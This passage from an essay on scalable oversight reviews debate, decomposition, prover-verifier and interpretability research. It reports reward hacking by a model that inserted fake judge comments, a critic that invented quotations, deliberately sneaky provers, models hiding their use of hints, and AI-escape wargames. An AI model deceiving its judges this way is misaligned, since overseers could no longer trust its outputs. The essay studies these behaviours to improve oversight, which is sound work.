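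The note contains no more information than a yes or a no. It helps because it answers a question about two cards, which the first judge can settle, though she can't settle the question about all three. It is also a good chunk because the detail it omits, whether the cards were 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, doesn't affect any later step.

Real people can easily add up three cards, so this example shows only what happens when each judge sees too little. Judges who each see a single step of an argument can likewise miss a flaw in how the steps combine.

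Halford and colleagues have a test for whether a relation survives being split into pairs. Suppose John played tennis at the school, and both John and Mark played soccer at the park. One can split these facts into two lists, one of who played what and the other of where people played each game. Recombining the lists gives exactly the original facts. If Mark also played soccer at the school, recombining the lists also puts John at the school playing soccer, which isn't one of the facts, so the split has lost information. The three cards fail this test completely. Splitting the four even arrangements into pairs and recombining them gives all eight arrangements.

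Halford and colleagues dispute the idea that any relation can be split by giving every combination its own name, such as "JTS" for John playing tennis at the school. They argue that somebody has to take in the whole combination to assign the name. They also think it implausible that people facing a new kind of task would have suitable names ready.

### Who has to think of the step in the middle

Torque serves the same purpose in the balance beam task as the note does in the card task. It summarizes everything about one side that affects the result, and a child can calculate it without thinking about the other side. Splitting a task that is too large for the judge depends on intermediate results like these. They must contain all the information from earlier steps that is used later, and the judge must be able to work them out or check them with concepts she already has.

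Devising such a method is harder than using it. Halford and colleagues point out that a person can multiply weight by distance on each side of a balance beam and compare the products without relating all four variables. Someone planning this method, however, has to understand that weight and distance on both sides together determine what the beam does. They say that a person who can't represent the structure of a task can't develop a method for it unless somebody teaches her. This agrees with Commons's condition that the new part of a higher-order action is how it coordinates lower-order ones.

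People can sometimes find the missing concept themselves. Hardiman and colleagues worked with 22 university students who didn't know the multiplication rule. For each problem, a student predicted what the beam would do, gave a reason if she could, and then watched the result. All 22 discovered the rule, after an average of 49 problems and a range of 30 to 88. Fourteen first stated a narrower rule, usually that a stack with twice as many blocks balances one that is twice as far out.

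These students could already multiply, and most mentioned distance within the first few problems. But those who counted the distance marks without a prompt started, on average, only around the 28th problem. Until then they mostly judged distances by eye, so they had no numbers to multiply. In another study, by Siegler and David Klahr, most university-age students learned the rule if they had a written record of earlier problems, if the researchers drew attention to the numbers, or both. Notes can therefore help people discover a concept as well as apply one.

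The students also had a lot of help. They saw the right answer on the beam after every guess. When someone proposed a wrong rule, the interviewer, who knew the right one, tried to set up a problem that contradicted it. Siegler's younger participants, who watched 36 problems without having to make predictions, learned little. So the experiment shows that people can invent an intermediate concept when they get reliable corrections, but not that they could do so for a question whose answer nobody knows.

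Under amplification, Christiano's textbook writers would have to find concepts for dividing up general relativity before any of them understood it. In debate, a more capable system can give the judge those concepts.

She also needs some reason to believe that it is the right one. With three cards, she can try the note on all eight arrangements, and with the beam she can let go and watch. The minister can't close the hospital to see what happens. If one debater gives her the average journey time to the next hospital, she can check the arithmetic and still not notice that some people would have to travel much longer. Suppose closure would leave 900 people with a 20-minute journey and 100 people beyond the mountain with a two-hour journey. The average is 30 minutes, which sounds acceptable. If an opponent mentions the 100 people, she has a better way to divide the question, and she can understand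 it even if she would never have thought of it.

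## Experiments with judges who know less than the debaters

The card and balance-beam tasks have an exact rule for combining the pieces, but most arguments don't. In 2020 Ought tested whether people could still check such arguments by judging each step separately, using arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. The people who judged a step saw neither the review nor the other steps.

### One step of an argument about a film

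For each review, an Ought employee read the full text and wrote a claim that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then built the best case for the claim, using a few subclaims, each supported by quotations. A second person who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

Some participants saw the claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step did. Ought also tried a shallower version, in which quotations supported the claim directly, and a version with only the claim.

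| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Each step, with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Participants who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. The 55% in the table comes from rejecting almost everything. Checking steps did better, and 10 of the 11 claims accepted this way were true. This might satisfy a supervisor who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims, even though the procedure rejected more than half of the true ones.

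However, Ought chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data. One setting determined whose estimate counted when participants disagreed about a step, and the other determined how high that estimate had to be for the step to pass. The best results came from using roughly the most sceptical participant's estimate and requiring only 23%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Few combinations worked well, because participants disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average rated most false claims as more likely true than not. As with repeated matrix checks, every extra step gave a true claim another chance to be rejected.

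Ought also found that in eight of nine cases where judges accepted a false claim, they did so because they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Both sound relevant, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing the rebuttal could use only quotations, which cannot show that evidence is missing.

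This mistake occurs in the step from the subclaims to the claim, where Commons's account predicts that a lower-stage judge will have the most trouble. But these participants presumably understood every idea involved, so judges can evidently fail at combining subclaims even when they are not at a lower stage than the person who wrote them.

Other errors arose because the evidence was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which seems to fit, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The clues were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, while a rebuttal was limited to 200. Judges rejected some true claims for a similar reason, since a paragraph can show that a reviewer likes a film even if no single sentence in it does.

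Ought warned against generalising from these results. Its employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they knew the purpose of the experiment. The claims also stayed close to the text, so even the longest arguments required little inference. The results don't establish that adding subclaims worked better than using quotations alone.

### Hidden passages and missing facts

In early debate experiments, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates of this kind didn't help in 2022, but that later studies found debate worked better than advice from a single expert. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and other researchers let the judge see everything, and debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

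Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online for experiments without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about scientific and technological developments. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

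Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would have given 50%. Questioning a single adviser, who might be defending either statement, barely changed their accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. In a larger pool of judgments made after debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those where the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A supervisor who acted only on these confident verdicts would have to set aside nearly three-quarters of the cases.

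Debate was less dependable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma had many of the right answers before the debate, but the debaters persuaded it to change them.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because of specialised content, not because they required long reasoning. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed lacks a fact that can be stated in one sentence, and she already has the concepts to understand it.

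### Critics who know more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) examines debate as a source of *reward labels*, the judgments of right or wrong that developers use to train a model. One model solved a problem and defended its answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or object. A weaker model, which could see the full problem and answer, then judged whether the answer was right. The baseline was the same procedure without the critic.

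The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

| Solver and judge | Task | Solved alone: solver, judge | Gain from the critic | Judge did its own checking: without critic, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
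| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |

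The gains are on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column covers only the judge's correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held for the three pairs where the critic helped and failed for the other two. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said instead of just summarising it. The gpt-oss judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain where the critic helped. Elasky and colleagues treat the two-condition explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

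When the critic helped, almost all of the gain came from its first objection, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. These judges needed only one good objection, so the results provide little evidence about whether following a dispute down through many levels works.

The puzzles come closest to testing whether a judge can use an idea it couldn't find itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, but once another model states a rule, Flash can check it against the example grids, as a child can test the torque rule by letting go of the beam. The comparison is limited because a model that fails to find a rule may still have the concepts to express it.

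### Advisers who settle their own disagreement

A judge can also leave most of the work to the advisers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues asked two strong models to work out together which of them was right. At each turn, both models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and then each kept its own answer or adopted the other's.

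Jiang and colleagues kept about 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, from science and other specialised fields, on which exactly one of the two advisers was right. The advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges.

| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
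| Independent advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

Debate was no better than chance here, since tossing a coin between the advisers' two answers would have given 50%. In a comparison with three levels of judge, collaboration scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for the two stronger levels.

The weakest judges gained most because they had the least to contribute. The advisers nearly always agreed, and when they did, the judge adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, so its accuracy was really the advisers' accuracy. Always believing the better adviser in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than the full procedure.

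Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are basically honest, and they warn of "agreement traps" in which both settle on a wrong answer. The judge doesn't have a reliable signal, because nothing protects her from advisers who want to mislead her. The result is still a useful warning for experiments on debate, because it shows that a weak judge's accuracy can rise a great deal even when she checks almost nothing.

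### Training a model to convince the judge

A model that practises against a judge can learn her weaknesses. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task properly. In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge decides the rewards.)

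The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below 67% but soon overtook the judge.

Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

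With a critic whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training. But progress levelled off after about 40% of the training, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why.

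Their success also depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably result in a persuaded judge unless developers restrict the players. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

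The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Comparing a quotation with the original takes no mathematical insight, so the judge was failing at a check it could understand. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored much of the lost accuracy.

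In one experiment, splitting the solution into short numbered steps didn't protect the judge. When the solver used this format without a critic, accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and fell quickly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format distracted the model from the maths. In another experiment, they used the true answers to train the critic. It soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, so a judge can remain wrong even with help from an honest expert.

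### What happens as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how oversight changes with the gap in ability between an overseer and its opponent. Many pairs of models played four games in which the overseer tried to stop or expose the opponent. The paper measures general ability by *Elo ratings* from a public ranking of chatbots. The Elo system comes from chess, where a player rated 400 points above her opponent should win about ten times as often as she loses.

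For each game, they fitted lines that relate a model's general rating to its skill in either role. They then calculated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points above it:

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decides which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
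| Wargames | Stops an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the gap grows. Debate seems to do best, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. Within the range of models tested, judges with greater general ability were better at judging debates, while stronger debaters were no better at deceiving them.

The figures are already calculated for an overseer that can use the best number of intermediate models, each trusted to oversee a slightly stronger one. Every link in this chain has to succeed, so if each of three links succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds only about 51% of the time.

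Such a chain also works only if the gap can be divided into small parts. Engels and colleagues treat general ability as a continuous scale, so they can always add another model in between. If AI systems instead differed by whole orders of complexity, as tasks do in Commons's model, adding more systems wouldn't help where the order changes, because one system would still have to judge reasoning a whole order above its own.

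### What the judges lacked

The judges in these experiments were at a disadvantage for different reasons. Ought's participants hadn't seen the text, and the people who read about supersonic flight didn't know certain facts. The weakened maths judge was allowed too little reasoning. Most of the AI judges were smaller or older models of the same general type as the debaters, and made more mistakes on the same kinds of problem.

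None of these disadvantages is clearly the one that stage theorists describe. Jiang and colleagues call hidden information a poor stand-in for a difference in ability, because even a knowledgeable judge can believe a lie if exposing it takes better reasoning than hers. A smaller model isn't a much better stand-in, since a judge that can solve two-thirds of the maths problems by itself must already have most of the concepts they require. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data, and that people who oversee a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

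Some of the judges may well have lacked an organising concept. Gemma-3-4B, for example, probably couldn't have made sense of every graduate-level physics question in Jiang and colleagues' test. But nobody measured which concepts each judge had before the experiment. A judge that failed might have lacked a concept or a fact, made a slip, or believed a bluff, and one that succeeded might already have had the concept.

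### An experiment that would test the missing concept

A direct test needs a problem in which the judge can check every step, and only the missing concept shows which conclusion follows. Comparisons of medical treatments can provide one. Suppose 1,000 patients take one of two drugs:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 290 of 500 recover (58%) |
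| Drug B | 320 of 400 recover (80%) | 40 of 100 recover (40%) | 360 of 500 recover (72%) |

Drug A does better in both groups, but drug B does better overall. Which is the better drug depends on what the groups are.

In the first version of the problem, group 1 was mildly ill before treatment and group 2 was severely ill. Doctors gave drug A mostly to severe cases. Drug B's overall figure is higher only because its patients were healthier to begin with, so drug A is better.

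In the second version, a coin toss decided who got which drug. Patients are now grouped by their blood pressure a week later, with normal pressure in group 1 and high pressure in group 2. Drug B brought far more patients into group 1, which is part of how it helps them. Comparing patients within each group would ignore that benefit, so the overall figures are the right ones to use, and they show that drug B is better.

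All the numbers are the same in both versions, so someone who can only check percentages cannot tell the versions apart. She needs to understand that a fair comparison must adjust for differences that existed before treatment, but not for differences that the treatment caused. The researchers would know the right answers because they would simulate the patients on a computer and set the drugs' effects themselves.

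They would first look for adults who calculate the percentages correctly and understand every sentence, but choose the same drug in both versions and can't explain how the versions differ. A second group of judges would solve both versions without help. Raters would also need to use Commons's criteria to confirm that the idea is an order above the calculations. Otherwise the experiment would test only whether people know a piece of statistics.

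Each judge would then read debates about new problems of the same kind. The debaters would earn money for winning, and a dishonest one could make a persuasive false argument. In the second version, he could say, "Always compare like with like, so look within each group," which sounds like expert advice but leads to the wrong drug in this case.

The researchers would compare several arrangements:

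- The judge reads the problem with no help.
- She hears one adviser, who is right half the time.
- She reads a whole debate.
- Different judges each see one step, including the step from the figures to the choice of drug.
- Judges who already have the concept read a debate but see only the figures that the debaters quote.

The last arrangement reproduces the hidden-text experiments. If debate helped the judges in that arrangement but not the judges who lack the concept, the earlier results would overstate how much debate helps a lower-stage judge.

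If splitting works across such a gap, judges without the concept should choose the right drug nearly as often as judges who have it. If stage theorists are right, judges without the concept should check the calculations just as well but choose the drug no better than chance, and splitting that last step further shouldn't help. With 200 independent verdicts in each arrangement, guessing would rarely get more than about 57% right, so the experiment could detect a modest benefit.

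Afterwards, every judge would solve new problems alone. Those who now succeed have learned the concept from the debate, so their later verdicts couldn't be used to test judging without it. The most interesting judges would be those who chose correctly during the debates but still fail alone, because they would show that a judge can get a reliable signal about reasoning without having the concept that organises it.

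This idea may be too easy, since some adults would grasp it in ten minutes. Researchers would want to repeat the experiment with concepts that take months to learn. They could also try it with a small AI model trained on text with every explanation of the concept removed, although it would be hard to be sure they had found them all.

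## Attempts to put superhuman reasoning into terms people can follow

The two-drug experiment would test a concept its designers already understand, but a superhuman system may rely on concepts nobody has named, and it may give no argument at all. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, outputs only a move and the continuations it calculated. If someone could work out the idea behind the move and express it in human terms, a weaker judge would have something to check.

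Part of a superhuman program's reasoning can be put into concepts people already have. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues could predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network, although the program had never seen a human game (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

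### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers. One layer that Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384 of them. The researchers defined a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had also explored. If z⁺ is the list of numbers at some point in the chosen line, and z⁻ is the list at the same point in a worse line, the weights had to satisfy

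v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point. In a toy network with three numbers per position, the chosen line might give (2, 5, 1) and the worse line (2, 1, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) would then score them 5 and 1. Schut and colleagues preferred weights with a small total size, so that most of them would be zero. (For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.)

They then tested whether each candidate was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the later one on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. For concepts that passed the test, going through a small set of examples 50 times could match 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed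 97.6% of the candidates.

The last filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in 17,184 positions from human games, and then from patterns in the same number from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

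People might still be able to learn some of the other 98%. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or patterns that fitted a single position, but a concept could also have failed because it takes long study or makes sense only together with many others. The search also covered only concepts that a weighted sum can detect, and it looked for only one per plan. So the concepts that reached human players were a small sample, chosen partly because they were easy to teach.

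### Teaching four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's strongest. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

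| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black could drive it away by advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

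Grandmasters know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues say the combination of the two surprised the player. Like the quasi-Riemann proof, this fits the organisational meaning of "new", which may help explain why a few examples were enough. By contrast, the children Carey studied had to acquire a concept of exact number, which took them a year and a half or more.

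The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, so nobody had to put them into words. Schut and colleagues still tried, describing one concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that such labels oversimplify. A judge couldn't tell a good move from a bad one using only the label.

The improvement is also weaker evidence of learning than the table suggests. The study included a comparison with random positions for the student network but not for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study session may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. The puzzles in the second test may also have been easier for some players, and there were only four players.

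A matching move doesn't prove understanding either. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same study, describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn. It involves gaining space while a pawn behind. Before any teaching, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. In a later puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's calculations, White presses on after that reply because the rook is badly placed there.

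The study measured whether experts could learn to find the moves. It didn't test whether they, or weaker players, could check a move without learning the concept. One way to check a move would be to play against it. Schut and colleagues suggest letting people try their own replies and see how AlphaZero answers, which would give a doubtful player some of the freedom an opponent has in debate. But if she lost every time, she would know only that she hadn't found a refutation.

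Players can also benefit from superhuman play without a full explanation of it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found human Go players had improved after superhuman programs appeared. But according to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), nobody yet understands the general concept behind move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, the most famous move by any of these programs.

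Language models can produce fluent explanations in words, but these may fit only the game position being explained. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, therefore score an explanation by how well its ideas apply to new positions. Leading models did badly and often just described surface features of the board. The average score nearly tripled with a new method that had the models look for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative.

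### Training a strong model to be checkable

Developers can train a system to write solutions that a weaker system can check, instead of interpreting the stronger system afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). The solver, or *prover*, was a large model from the GPT-4 family, and the checker, or *verifier*, was trained with about a thousandth as much computation.

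The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover is then trained in two roles, helpful and sneaky. In both, it is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but these must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the old errors no longer get high ratings and the prover has to find new ones.

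OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of a trick from late in training. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. The sneaky solution gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, and the mistake is in turning the words into arithmetic.

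Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited by having 75 participants judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or notes. For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and then became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these as they did judging solutions from the model before this training. With prover-verifier training, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round and ended about level with their results on the original solutions. The method therefore kept solutions readable as the model improved, but didn't make them much more readable than the original model's.

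The checkable prover achieved only about half of the possible gain in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. A later paper reports accuracies of about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only on answers.

As training went on, people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This was a flawed pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. But one would expect the decline, since each new verifier learns from the prover's latest misleading solutions and the human judges don't. The training makes honest solutions easier to check but also makes the sneaky prover more convincing, so it doesn't by itself give people a reliable way to tell whether a solution is correct.

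The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When it had a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions became rambling. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to check anything, though they can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the failure. If they are right, splitting work into clear steps helps only judges above some minimum ability.

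All the human judges presumably understood school maths and lacked only time. The method also needs problems with known answers, because training the prover and verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct. For claims that nobody can assess, developers would have to hope that the clear writing the prover learned on easier problems carries over.

### Translating a finished solution

Other researchers have moved checking to when the model is used, or separated it from solving. According to Zhang and colleagues, Noga Amit and others train a model to prove each answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier. The verifier must reject wrong answers from any prover, but the model only has to produce proofs that the verifier accepts on typical questions.

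Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, leave the solver unchanged and train a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions for the verifier. They use small open models and school maths problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only on answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
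| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, but the comparison may favor the translator. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its poor result. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

A translation counts as "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the original, even if the steps in between are entirely different, and 99.8% met that standard. The translator also has to keep the answer when the solver is wrong, as it was 43% of the time. Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong in the theoretical game, a faithful translator has to convince the verifier of something false, just as a sneaky one does, so the judge's protection has to come from the verifier.

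### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Kirchner and colleagues' prover, which was rewarded only for correct answers, shows that such training can make the writing unintelligible. Even readable writing may not show what produced the answer. *TRACE* (2026) summarises experiments in which models often kept the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted their written reasoning. In later experiments by Chen and others, models trained by reinforcement learning used hints but mentioned them less than half the time.

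Suppose a physics question comes with a stray note that the answer is C. A model answers C and writes four sensible lines of physics. The judge can follow all four lines and still not discover that the model chose C because of the note.

Whether reasoning is readable also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that some rely on a strong AI model to judge it. A strong model can easily fill in missing steps, so it may pass text that reads smoothly but omits the step a weaker reader most needed.

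### A record, or an argument built for the judge

A faithful record describes how a system reached its answer, including the dead ends. An argument built for the judge gives her grounds to accept the answer, whether or not the system used them. Kirchner and colleagues point out that either can exist without the other. A complete record might be too complicated for anyone to follow, and a clear solution may reveal nothing about how the model found it.

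To decide whether a claim is true, the judge needs the argument but doesn't need to know how it was found. The kernel could check the shortened Riemann proof without information about how Claude had found it, and mathematicians confirmed Ramanujan's formulas without working out how he had arrived at them. But the judge must be able to check the argument, not just find it convincing. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which AI explanations helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

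Earlier failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is valid, but they can affect how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose an AI system tests a drug that has no effect by running 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the system reports only an analysis that shows a benefit, the judge can check every calculation in it and find no mistake. She needs the record of the other 19 to see how weak the evidence is.

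A supervisor also needs the record to answer questions about the system, such as whether it cheated or followed a hint. Rewarding a model for reasoning that a judge approves of could spoil the record for this purpose. Kirchner and colleagues warn that it may teach the model to hide its intentions, and suggest leaving the working alone and training a second model to write the justification. The judge could then check the justification while a supervisor looked for signs of cheating in the working. But if the first model isn't rewarded for clear working, its working may become as unintelligible as the solutions of the prover they trained only for correctness.
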